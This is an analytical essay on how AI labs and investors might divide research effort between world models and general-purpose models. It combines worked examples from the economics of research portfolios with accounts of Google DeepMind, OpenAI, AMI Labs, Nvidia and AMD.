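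H = ½ × [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For ε = 1, which is the most that a robot can earn in one step, the results are

δ = 0.01: H = 11 steps

δ = 0.0001: H = 101 steps

If the robot chooses a movement every quarter of a second, these horizons are about 3 seconds and 25 seconds. Making the model a hundred times as accurate makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. The formula describes the worst case, so many models will do better. But it assumes a finite number of states and actions, and nobody can measure δ for every situation in a real kitchen. A lab can use the formula to see how planning distance depends on accuracy, but not to certify a robot.

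Some world model errors show up early enough to correct. *When World Models Lie* (2026) studies a safety filter, a program that uses a world model to judge whether a robot's situation is safe. If the model is wrong, the filter can be overconfident in dangerous situations. The paper's method compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes, estimates the current error and adjusts the safety judgement to allow for it. This should help when errors build up gradually, as when a plate begins to slip, but probably less when the first sign of an error is a broken plate.

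Wang and colleagues stress that a model used for testing must be sufficiently independent of the system it tests. Otherwise the two may share a flaw, as with the car that learned to drive and took its safety test in the same simulated city. They also note that a model can contain all the information needed to predict rewards but lack information that matters for safety. If the reward is the number of plates the robot clears, the model could leave out a child's hand resting on the table, because the hand doesn't change that number.

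### Waiting for AI to do the research

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that AI models increasingly help develop their successors. He said this had driven the recent leap in his company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

A lab could reasonably conclude that it should spend nothing on world models yet. AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, which general-purpose models handle well without a separate world model. If these models soon do most of the research, a lab that waits until 2029 could have them build a world model for a fraction of today's cost. By then it would also know more about whether it needs one. If it starts now, it may pay people for years to find ideas that AI would later produce in weeks.

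The timing is uncertain. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Kavukcuoglu gave no details of how Google applies self-improvement and also credited other causes. It mentions that AlphaEvolve, a Google agent, made a key part of Gemini's architecture 23 per cent faster in 2025. That gain is useful but far too small to justify waiting, so the argument depends on much larger gains to come.

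Even if those gains arrive, they may not speed up the whole project. Suppose a world model for robots takes two years of collecting recordings and then two years of research, and that from the end of 2028 AI does the research ten times as fast. A lab that starts collecting at the end of 2026 finishes in early 2029, while one that starts at the end of 2028 finishes in early 2031. Both labs get the same research gains, so waiting puts the second lab two years behind without making its research any faster or cheaper. Waiting saves money only if the recordings turn out to be useless or if AI also makes them much cheaper to collect, for example by running robots without human operators.

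Google's experience gives some support to both sides. Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that many of the advances in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 began a year or more earlier, on parallel tracks. Xataka puts the lead time for much of the improvement in Gemini 4 at only six or seven months. Research may be getting faster, which would support the case for waiting. But Google could move this quickly because it already had the chips, data centres and researchers. Xataka notes that Alphabet has pursued its strategy of doing everything in-house for a decade. A lab that has no robots, recordings or specialists in 2029 would have to acquire them before it could make much use of an AI researcher.

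Waiting therefore makes more sense for research that AI is likely to speed up than for collecting data and building hardware. A lab can't separate the two completely, because someone has to decide what to record. The LeJEPA experiment suggests that two years of recording robots at work could produce a poor basis for a world model, and a lab with no researchers in the field might discover this only after paying for the recordings. It would also have trouble judging what an AI system built for it. Kavukcuoglu says Google will keep humans in charge of self-improvement, but their oversight does little good if none of them can tell that a simulator has made wet plates too easy to grip.

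## Dividing a research budget between uncertain directions

A lab that can't tell whether its goal requires a world model can fund two directions at once. This takes people and computers away from the direction that looks more promising, so it makes sense only if those people and computers would have added little there. Economists and philosophers of science have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, and simple arithmetic captures much of what they found.

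### A budget for two directions

Suppose a lab wants a robot that can clear a table, and expects to get one either from general-purpose models or from world models. A direction that receives a share x of the budget succeeds with probability

a × (1 − e^(−5x))

Here a is the chance of success with unlimited money, and the 5 sets how quickly returns diminish. A tenth of the budget gives a direction 39 per cent of that chance, and half gives it 92 per cent. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), a philosophical study of how scientists should divide their efforts, uses a curve of the same shape. Let a be 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.3 for world models, and assume that success in one is independent of success in the other. All these numbers are invented.

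| General-purpose / world models | General-purpose models succeed | World models succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 69.5% | 0% | 69.5% |
| 90 / 10 | 69.2% | 11.8% | 72.9% |
| 80 / 20 | 68.7% | 19.0% | 74.7% |
| 67 / 33 | 67.5% | 24.2% | 75.4% |
| 50 / 50 | 64.3% | 27.5% | 74.1% |
| 0 / 100 | 0% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

Spending the last tenth of the budget on general-purpose models raises their chance of success only from 69.2 to 69.5 per cent. Spending it on world models instead gives them an 11.8 per cent chance of success. The lab needs world models to succeed only if general-purpose models fail, which happens about three times in ten, so its overall chance of success is 3.3 percentage points higher than if it spent the whole budget on general-purpose models.

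The best split is about two-thirds to one-third, but any split between 80/20 and 50/50 comes within 1.3 points of it. Spending the first tenth of the budget on the hedge provides more than half of the possible gain. A lab that has decided to hedge this way therefore has little reason to argue about whether the hedge should get 25 or 35 per cent.

The invented probabilities matter more. With 0.9 for general-purpose models and 0.1 for world models, the best split is 94/6, which improves on putting the whole budget into general-purpose models by less than a tenth of a point. The best split also depends on what each success is worth. In the table, two successes are worth no more than one, which is reasonable if both would produce the same robot. If the two directions would lead to separate products whose profits add up, and success with general-purpose models were worth ten times as much as success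 with world models, the best split for the original probabilities would be about 81/19.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence of diminishing returns in real research. But nobody has measured how returns change with spending in either of these directions, and they might not diminish at all over the range a lab can afford. If each tenth of the budget spent on general-purpose models added 7 percentage points to their chance of success, spending everything on them would give a 70 per cent chance of success, and a 90/10 split only 67.4 per cent.

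### When concentration wins

The example assumes that the two directions succeed or fail independently. The table below keeps the same curves and the same values of a, but changes how the directions are related. If the lab spends everything on general-purpose models, its chance of success is 69.5 per cent in every row.

| Relationship between the directions | Best split | Chance with the best split | Chance with 80/20 |
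|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them can work | 58 / 42 | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Independent | 67 / 33 | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| World models can work only if general-purpose models can too | 100 / 0 | 69.5% | 69.1% |

A hedge is worth most if it would succeed where the main bet fails. LeCun's view of robots implies something like this, with world models succeeding where language models fail. But both directions would fail if robots lacked hands that can grip a wet plate, or if both teams trained on the same bad recordings. PAN is a world model built on top of Qwen's language model. A lab that builds a world model on its own language model in this way may also have less of a hedge than its budget suggests.

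Set-up costs can make a small hedge worse than none. Suppose a world-model team can achieve nothing until it has spent a quarter of the lab's budget on robots, recordings and specialists. If the lab gives the team only 20 per cent, the team can't finish setting up, and the lab's chance of success falls to 68.7 per cent. The lab does best by giving the team 46 per cent, including the set-up cost, for a 72.1 per cent chance. If setting up takes more than about 37 per cent of the budget, the lab should spend everything on general-purpose models. Adapting a public model such as PAN 2 can sometimes avoid the problem by lowering the set-up cost.

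Returns may also rise with scale before they diminish. Kitcher describes this case with a second curve. If s is a direction's funding as a fraction of the amount it can usefully absorb, its chance of success is

a × (3s² − 2s³)

Suppose each direction can use at most $400 million. A lab with $400 million has a 70 per cent chance of success if it spends everything on general-purpose models, 63.9 per cent with an 80/20 split, and 55.6 per cent with the two-to-one split that was best before. A lab with $1 billion can fund both directions fully and has a 79 per cent chance. The smaller lab should therefore concentrate its budget and the larger one should spread it, even if they agree on every fact about the technology.

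Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) make the same exception in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. They argue that society should usually fund several parallel projects on a problem worth solving, unless the returns to scale are large enough to outweigh the benefits of diversity.

### Weitzman's rule for the order of search

A lab can also try directions one after another and stop when it has a good enough result. Suppose two projects each cost 1. A long shot has a 20 per cent chance of a result worth 10, and a safer project has an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 6. Failure is worth nothing, and the lab will use only the better result. On its own, the safer project has an expected profit of 3.8 and the long shot 1, so it seems natural to begin with the safer one.

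Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved that the lab should begin with the long shot. His rule gives each project an index, which is the value of a result already in hand that would make the project just barely worth trying. For a project that costs c and has a probability p of a result worth R, the index z satisfies c = p(R − z), so

z = R − c/p

long shot: 10 − 1/0.2 = 5

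safer project: 6 − 1/0.8 = 4.75

The lab tries the project with the highest index first, and stops once it has a result worth more than the index of every project that remains. The expected profits are

long shot first: −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1 + 0.8 × 6) = 4.04

safer project first: −1 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.2 × 10) = 4.00

If the lab begins with the safer project and it succeeds, the long shot is no longer worth trying, because it would cost 1 for a 20 per cent chance of adding 4, an expected gain of only 0.8. Starting with the safer project therefore usually means missing the chance of a result worth 10. If the lab begins with the long shot and the long shot fails, it can still turn to the safer project.

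In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two production methods. The alpha method costs 15, takes one period and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. The omega method costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with a probability of 20 per cent and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and has the higher expected saving. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, the company should still start with omega, because its expected profit is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

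In both examples the better order adds only about 1 per cent to the expected profit, while a mistake about the conditions can reduce it by much more. If the lab turns out to have money for only one of its two projects, starting with the long shot reduces its expected profit from 3.8 to 1. Weitzman warns that the rule can fail when a searcher can't try every option, and that a binding deadline favours less risky projects.

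Weitzman also gives an exception that fits general-purpose models well. It may make sense to start with a project that earns money while the search continues, even if the lab expects to replace it eventually. General-purpose models already have paying customers, so a company can reasonably develop them first even if a world model has the higher index. His rule also assumes that the projects are independent and that the lab can't run them at the same time.

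Another assumption is that the lab must test a project before it can use the result. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this assumption and finds that doing so can change both the order of search and when to stop. For instance, a robot company can adopt a general-purpose model as its controller without first paying for a full comparison. This saves money, but the company may find out only later that the model breaks plates.

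### Parallel prototypes

When results are urgent, trying one project at a time may take too long. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the RAND Corporation, recommended that the US Air Force run projects in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, was unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts an example from Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then have a 40 per cent chance of showing that its design is good. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop, and a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops a good design if it has found one, and otherwise a poor one. The last column adds $1 million for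 each month before the aircraft is ready.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype is worth building even if delay costs nothing, because it costs $10 million and saves $12 million on average by raising the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent. A third is worth building only if delay costs money.

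Scherer objects that Nelson left out building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three in sequence and stops at the first good design, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once is better than this sequence if a month's delay costs more than about $0.5 million. A lab's choice therefore depends on what it would lose if a competitor finished first.

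In Scherer's simulations of projects with a 1 per cent chance of success, spreading trials over two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little. This suggests that a lab could fund several small world-model projects, wait for the results, and then fund a second group. Scherer assumed that researchers learn nothing from failed trials. The case for working in rounds would be stronger if they did learn from earlier trials, but a lab has a reason to run projects at the same time if they can help one another along the way.

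The wartime atomic bomb project had the money and urgency to fund parallel work on a very large scale. US authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb. In May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. Scherer notes that the apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but less than a year later the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. If the project had funded only its 1941 favourites, it would have relied heavily on a method that nobody could make work in time, although it later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

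### Paying to keep an option open

A prototype can be worth building even when the full project is not. Suppose a world-model project costs $100 million, has a 30 per cent chance of working, and would earn $250 million if it did. Its expected profit is 0.3 × $250 million − $100 million, a loss of $25 million, so the lab should reject it. Now suppose a $10 million pilot would reveal whether the full project would work. The lab would continue only after a good result, and its expected profit in millions of dollars would be

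−10 + 0.3 × (250 − 100) = +35

The pilot has bought an option, meaning the right to go ahead later without the duty to do so. Real pilots are less reliable. If this one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the project would work, it will look good 38 per cent of the time. That includes 24 per cent in which the project would really work and 14 per cent in which it wouldn't. The expected profit is then

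−10 + 0.24 × 250 − 0.38 × 100 = +12

The pilot's result has to be correct about 70 per cent of the time for the pilot to cover its cost. It must also be able to change the lab's decision. A lab that would go ahead regardless of the result wastes the $10 million it spends on the pilot, and expects to lose $35 million in total.

Pilots are less informative when a research direction needs a minimum scale to work, because a small team may fail only for lack of scale. If a world model becomes useful only after training on a million hours of video, a pilot with a thousand hours will probably look bad even if the direction is sound. A lab can partly avoid this problem by testing for an improvement that should already appear at small scale. For example, it can compare how many demonstrations a robot needs with and without video prediction.

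A small team may also be worth keeping for what it knows. If general-purpose models stall, the team can start a larger project without first spending a year on recruitment. This adds to the value of the hedge only if the lab would have the money to expand the team then.

### Minority programmes

Whole research fields face the same problem as labs, but nobody controls a field's budget. Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. The chemists all agree that a chemist who uses photographs is more likely to succeed, so they all use them, and in Kitcher's story they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist chose reasonably, but the field would have done better if some of them had chosen the less promising method.

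Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better for the field, even if the evidence at the time favoured their opponents. But historians more readily remember the minorities that turned out to be right, so the example doesn't show that every unpopular theory deserves support.

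Ambition can lead a field to divide its researchers better. Suppose 100 researchers face the choice in the budget example, with each counting as 1 per cent of the budget, and exactly one of the two directions can work. If each researcher picks the more promising direction, all 100 work on general-purpose models, and the field has a 69.5 per cent chance of success. Suppose instead that they all want a prize, which everyone in the successful direction is equally likely to win. Each member of a smaller group has a larger share of that group's chance, so some researchers switch to world models. They stop switching when 77 work on general-purpose models and 23 on world models, which gives the field an 89.0 per cent chance of success. The best division, 58 to 42, would give it a 92.5 per cent chance.

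The prize works less well when a direction needs many people before it can achieve anything. A researcher who switches to it alone has almost no chance of success, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. For world models, this means a well-funded company or institute can start a programme that a hundred sympathetic researchers acting separately could not.

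### Why researchers crowd together

Even with the prize, too many researchers chose the popular direction. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) explain why in *On the Direction of Innovation*, using a model of two researchers and two problems. For example, suppose solving one problem is worth 10 and solving the other is worth 6. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 75 per cent chance.

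both on the more valuable problem: 0.75 × 10 = 7.5

one on each: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

One researcher on each problem is therefore best for society. But a researcher who joins a colleague on the more valuable problem can expect half of 7.5, or 3.75, while working alone on the other problem brings 3. Both choose the more valuable problem, because part of the second researcher's gain comes out of the colleague's expected reward. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that patents don't solve this, because a patent rewards whoever solves a problem but gives nobody the exclusive right to work on it.

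Rival companies also tend to choose similar methods for the same problem. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a company that tries a different method raises the chance that one company succeeds when the other fails. Society gains from this, but the company ignores the benefit to its rival when choosing a method. Competition can also lead companies to take too much risk, so a field may contain many risky projects that all depend on the same idea.

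Bryan and Lemus, in an abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2017), add that companies race towards easy projects, and that patents and prizes can make the direction of research worse. A policy to correct the direction would have to factor in inventions that nobody has made yet, which is hard for any government.

Researchers also have less incentive to do work that will pay off only later, because by then somebody else may have improved on it and taken the profits. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) models this with a scientist who divides a year between a technology that sells now and one that may replace it. Suppose the second technology has an even chance of replacing the first, each improvement raises quality by half, and the scientist's chance of improving a technology grows with the square root of the time spent on it. If rivals have a 50 per cent chance of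 overtaking the scientist's work, the scientist gives the future technology 4 per cent of the year, although 13 per cent would be best for society. If that chance rises to 90 per cent, the scientist's share falls to 0.2 per cent, while the best share for society rises to 15 per cent.

AI companies overtake one another's models within months, so this effect could be strong for a world model that robots will need in five years. Acemoglu thinks differences in researchers' skills and beliefs partly offset it, because some researchers will work on the neglected technology even when it doesn't maximise their profits. A lab director who funds a minority like this may therefore benefit the field in ways that earn the lab nothing.

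### How concentrated AI research has become

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their extracted keywords, less than 4 per cent of that year's total. In 2025, 3,720 papers did, or about 19 per cent.

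World models remained a very small topic. The keyword appeared on 4 papers in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, or 0.2 per cent of that year's total. "Large language models" appeared on about 1,296 papers in 2025, 32 times as many. These counts understate the work on world models, because researchers also publish it under other keywords, such as video generation, which had 84 papers, and reinforcement learning.

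Khanbayov and Kurban list world models among the topics that might soon grow much faster. They based the list on signs such as recent rapid growth and papers at several conferences. When they applied the same signs to topics in 2022, 27 per cent of the topics they selected had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5 per cent of all the topics they tested. Using the signs therefore doubled the chance of selecting a fast-growing topic, but most of the selected topics still didn't triple.

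Other studies also find that topics are narrowing, though not only around language models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, published in November 2026, reports that computer science papers have become more similar in topic as researchers gather around deep learning and generative AI, while the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares paper counts in 2022–2024 with those in 2019–2021. The number of papers on language models grew 2.39-fold, but seven of the ten fastest-growing topics concerned vision, including image generation and video understanding. The five topics that shrank most all belonged to machine learning. One was offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recordings without further trial and error, and which robot labs need when trial and error would break things. However,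 Khanbayov and Kurban found that offline reinforcement learning grew after 2022, so the result depends on which papers a study includes and how it sorts them.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that concentrating on language models and similar systems slows progress by narrowing the search for better designs. The paper relies partly on LeCun's argument about compounding errors, but the case for diversity doesn't depend on it, since a second direction can be worth funding even when the first has no known flaw.

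If language models are the best direction for most purposes, most researchers should work on them, so their large share of papers doesn't prove that the field has made a mistake. The total number of papers also grew about eightfold between 2017 and 2025, so a topic can lose much of its share and still gain researchers. Reinforcement learning grew from about 138 papers to 1,202 over the same period. Conference papers also don't show how companies spend their money, because companies leave much of their work unpublished. The counts do make it more plausible that world models meet one of Kitcher's conditions for a minority programme. Because there are so few papers on world models, an additional team working on them is less likely to repeat others' work than an additional team working on language models.

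### The lab, the investor and society

A lab should count only the benefits it can capture, and other labs' research may serve as its hedge. Suppose that whenever world models can work, some other company will build one and sell access in time. In the budget example with independent directions, the lab then has a 78.7 per cent chance of getting its robot if it spends everything on general-purpose models, and 78.1 per cent with an 80/20 split. It should spend everything on general-purpose models and buy access to a world model if it turns out to need one. But if every lab reasons this way, nobody builds the world model. A lab's own hedge is worth more if it expects rivals to keep their models to themselves, or if arriving two years late would lose it the market.

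An investor can spread money across companies without dividing any company's budget. If a world-model team has large set-up costs, owning shares in two specialised companies may be better than owning shares in one that does both jobs badly. The investor also has to consider price. Suppose a world-model start-up costs $3 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $50 billion, while a developer of general-purpose models costs $800 billion and has a 70 per cent chance of being worth $1 trillion. If both are worth nothing otherwise, their expected values are $5 billion and $700 billion. Relative to its price, the start-up is the better investment, although it will probably fail. Where investors put their money is therefore poor evidence of which direction is more likely to work.

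Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a research portfolio differs from a financial one because often only the best project matters. If two companies try to build the same robot, society gains almost as much from one success as from two, whichever company succeeds, but each company cares a great deal about which one wins. Scherer adds that inventions often benefit society more than they benefit the inventor. This justifies more parallel projects than companies would choose for profit, although a race to be first can bring the number they choose closer to what is best for society.

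A government that wanted more diversity could pay for robot recordings that any lab may use, or fund a few world-model teams large enough to have a chance of succeeding. It wouldn't need to persuade every company to hedge. If set-up costs are high, ten labs that each spend a tenth of their budget on world models may achieve nothing. Concentrating the same money in one lab that works only on world models would give the field a second route, even if the other nine ignored them.

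## How labs and investors have spread their bets

The large AI labs don't publish what they spend on world models, so nobody can compare the splits above with real budgets. But companies do announce what they build, buy and close. Since late 2025, Google has continued to pursue both directions, OpenAI has closed its video generator and dissolved its robotics team, and LeCun has left Meta to start a company. The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion. Anthropic has concentrated on language and code.

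### Both directions in one lab

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Genie and SIMA, an agent that uses Gemini to follow instructions in virtual worlds. In its December 2025 podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*, Hassabis described connecting SIMA to Genie, so that SIMA tries to carry out a task while Genie generates the world around it. Together they might work through millions of increasingly difficult tasks without human help. Hassabis acknowledged that Genie can get the physics wrong, and said researchers were using game engines, which simulate physics accurately, to build a benchmark for it.

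In the same episode, Hassabis said that "50% of our effort is on scaling, 50% of it is on innovation". He offered this as a rough way to think about Google DeepMind's effort, and didn't say whether he was counting researchers, money or chips. Innovation also covers much more than world models, including continual learning and ways for a model to estimate its own uncertainty, and Google hasn't published the share that goes to world models.

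The two halves also overlap. A month later Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up itself involves innovation, and that Google could pursue both "with maximum force". No lab can literally put maximum force into both, because a chip training Genie can't train Gemini at the same time. Google comes closer than most because it has so many chips and researchers.

Hassabis said he wanted both because language models had learned more about the world than he expected, but much of what a robot needs, such as the angles of its motors, is hard to put into words. In June 2026 he doubted that models which improve themselves through text and code alone, such as Anthropic's Mythos, would lead to human-level AI, according to 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026). His argument is that AI needs sensory data, which doesn't by itself justify building Genie as a separate model.

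Hassabis made these statements before Kavukcuoglu took over in August. By then Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, and two leading researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, had left for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October, despite setbacks that might have led it to cut side projects. Most of the work was probably done before August, so the next version will be a better test of whether the new leadership wants to keep Genie as a hedge.

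Connecting the two directions makes the hedge cheaper but less independent. According to Google DeepMind, Genie 4 relies on Gemini Omni for realistic appearance and behaviour, and on other Gemini models to keep its scenes coherent. If Gemini stopped improving, Genie would lose one source of improvement. But Google would still have a team that knows how to build simulators, and Waymo, which also belongs to Alphabet, would still need them to test its cars. That gives Google a reason to keep the team even if human-level AI turns out not to require a world model.

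Alphabet has also bet on outside companies. Bonk (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, puts Google's planned investment in Anthropic at up to $40 billion, including $10 billion in April 2026. Alphabet will therefore profit if Anthropic succeeds with text and code, the route that Hassabis doubts. Nolan adds that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, set up the company to automate research. If AI ends up doing most of the design work on world models, as the argument for waiting assumes, Alphabet will own part of a company that specialises in automating research.

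### Starting teams and folding them back in

OpenAI has closed a robotics team twice. It wound down the first in 2020, according to Shao in Fortune. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later gave two reasons, the shortage of robot data and a more efficient path to human-level AI. OpenAI concentrated on language models instead and released ChatGPT in 2022, so the decision paid off commercially.

OpenAI also had to rebuild its robotics team in 2024. That year it announced a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, but Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI. OpenAI is now working on a humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show in public in 2027. If OpenAI had kept a small robotics team after 2020, it might have developed a humanoid sooner, or the team might have spent four years waiting for data that nobody had.

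OpenAI's video generator, Sora, began as a separate project. OpenAI showed it in 2024 and presented it as a step towards simulating the physical world. In September 2025 it released Sora 2, with an app for making and sharing short clips. The app quickly reached the top of Apple's App Store, then fell in the rankings. City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* reports that Disney signed a three-year deal late in 2025 to license more than 200 characters for Sora. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

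OpenAI announced the end of the Sora app on 24 March 2026. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told staff the company was shutting down all products based on its video models. Some employees had been surprised at how many resources Sora received given how little demand there seemed to be. City AM describes video generation as one of the most power-hungry uses of AI, and quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on the company's "hard choices" over computing capacity. Disney dropped its $1 billion investment, but OpenAI had raised more than $120 billion, and the chips that Sora used may have mattered more to it than the money.

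When OpenAI dropped Sora as a product, it at first kept the research as a hedge. A spokesperson said the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the world to advance robotics, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI спира видео генератора Sora*, which draws on Bloomberg. This is consistent with what OpenAI later told Shao, that at the start of 2026 its researchers assumed the best way to make progress on robots was to build on models such as Sora.

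By November they had changed their minds, because GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research group, under Mark Chen, and its applied robotics and hardware teams into its product organisation, under Greg Brockman. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem.

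OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the construction claim for robots, because its researchers have probably seen results that they haven't published. But the company also needed to save money. Shao cites a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to welcome the conclusion that it didn't need a separate team. Unpublished results and financial pressure could each have led to the same reorganisation, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

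OpenAI says it remains committed to robots, and it has kept the researchers and the hardware. But it no longer has a group with its own budget and a leader whose job depends on robots working. If Astra's successors still can't load a dishwasher in 2028, the people best able to explain why may be working on other projects.

In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. The start-up's founders are the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora research lead Bill Peebles and the investor Sujay Jaswa. OpenAI would receive a stake in return, according to Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo*, but the companies hadn't closed the deal. It was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights. The deal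 could recover some of what OpenAI spent, but it would do little to restore Sora as a hedge, because film-makers will pay for shots that look right whether or not a robot could learn from them.

### Leaving the work to a separate company

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, where he and his colleagues developed the JEPA models. Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. The next month LeCun co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money.

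AMI Labs doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years. If its $1.03 billion had to last that long, the company could spend about $200 million a year. Its first announced partner is Nabla, whose software writes notes on doctors' conversations with patients. Nabla is a convenient choice because Alexandre LeBrun runs both companies. But writing medical notes is mostly a language task, so success there would be weak evidence that world models can do what language models can't.

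A separate company protects a long project better than a large lab can. OpenAI's executives could take chips away from Sora as soon as their main products needed them, but nobody at Meta can move AMI Labs' money to a chatbot. But AMI Labs has no profitable business to support it, so it will need more money from investors if its research takes longer than planned, and it has no other bet to fall back on if this one fails.

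The arrangement is much less useful to Meta. LeCun left because he thought Meta and its competitors were heading for a dead end with language models, so Meta didn't plan his company, AMI Labs, as a hedge. Meta still has the published research and the code for V-JEPA 2, but it has lost LeCun and Mike Rabbat, a co-author who now runs world-model research at AMI Labs. When he left, LeCun said Meta would be a partner of AMI Labs. That might give Meta access to the technology, but it won't profit from the company's success unless it also owns shares. Alphabet did better when Dean left to start Discovery Loop, because it became both an investor and a supplier.

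Giving up a second research direction makes most sense for a lab that is strong in its first. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a May 2026 commentary from Second Thoughts, argues that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and attributes this to dysfunction and leadership changes. If that is right, Meta let its most distinctive research go while it was behind in its main field. However, Meta may have had little choice, since no company can make a researcher stay.

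A start-up that will probably fail can still be worth its price, so AMI Labs' investors don't have to believe that LeCun is right. The company was valued at about $4.5 billion, including the new money. If success would make it worth $50 billion, a 9 per cent chance of success is enough for investors to break even on average, before allowing for the time they would have to wait and the dilution of their stakes by later investors.

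### Buying shares and buying companies

Nvidia is in an unusual position because both language models and world models run on its chips. It invested in AMI Labs, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It also builds the Cosmos world models and has a partnership with Wayve, which develops self-driving software and its own world models.

City AM describes chipmakers investing in AI companies that then buy their chips. Critics see money circulating in a closed loop, while defenders call it ordinary vendor financing, in which a supplier helps customers to pay. An investment by Nvidia may win or keep a customer, so it isn't simply a judgement that the company's approach will work. Nvidia has a similar reason to publish Cosmos openly, since a robot company that adapts Cosmos will probably run it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia loses if both directions stall, or if developers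 learn to do the same work with far fewer chips.

A small stake doesn't give an investor control. Nvidia's venture fund invested in World Labs in 2024, but AMD, Nvidia's main rival, is now buying the company.

AMD committed to World Labs in stages. In 2025 it began a technical partnership to make the start-up's models train and run well on AMD's chips. Early in 2026 it joined a $1 billion funding round, according to CNA. On 28 September it agreed to buy the whole company for $8.2 billion in shares. Through the partnership and first investment, AMD could learn how good the team was before agreeing to buy the company, although a start-up's price can rise while the buyer waits.

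Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, writes that buying World Labs should help AMD design products for new uses of AI and compete with Nvidia. A new chip takes years to design, so AMD has to guess now what its customers will run around 2030. If robots and simulators turn out to need a different kind of chip, a team that builds world models may notice early. The purchase is a hedge against a change in demand, and AMD's reasons for it have little to do with whether human-level AI requires world models. It could benefit AMD even if language models remain the main route to more capable AI.

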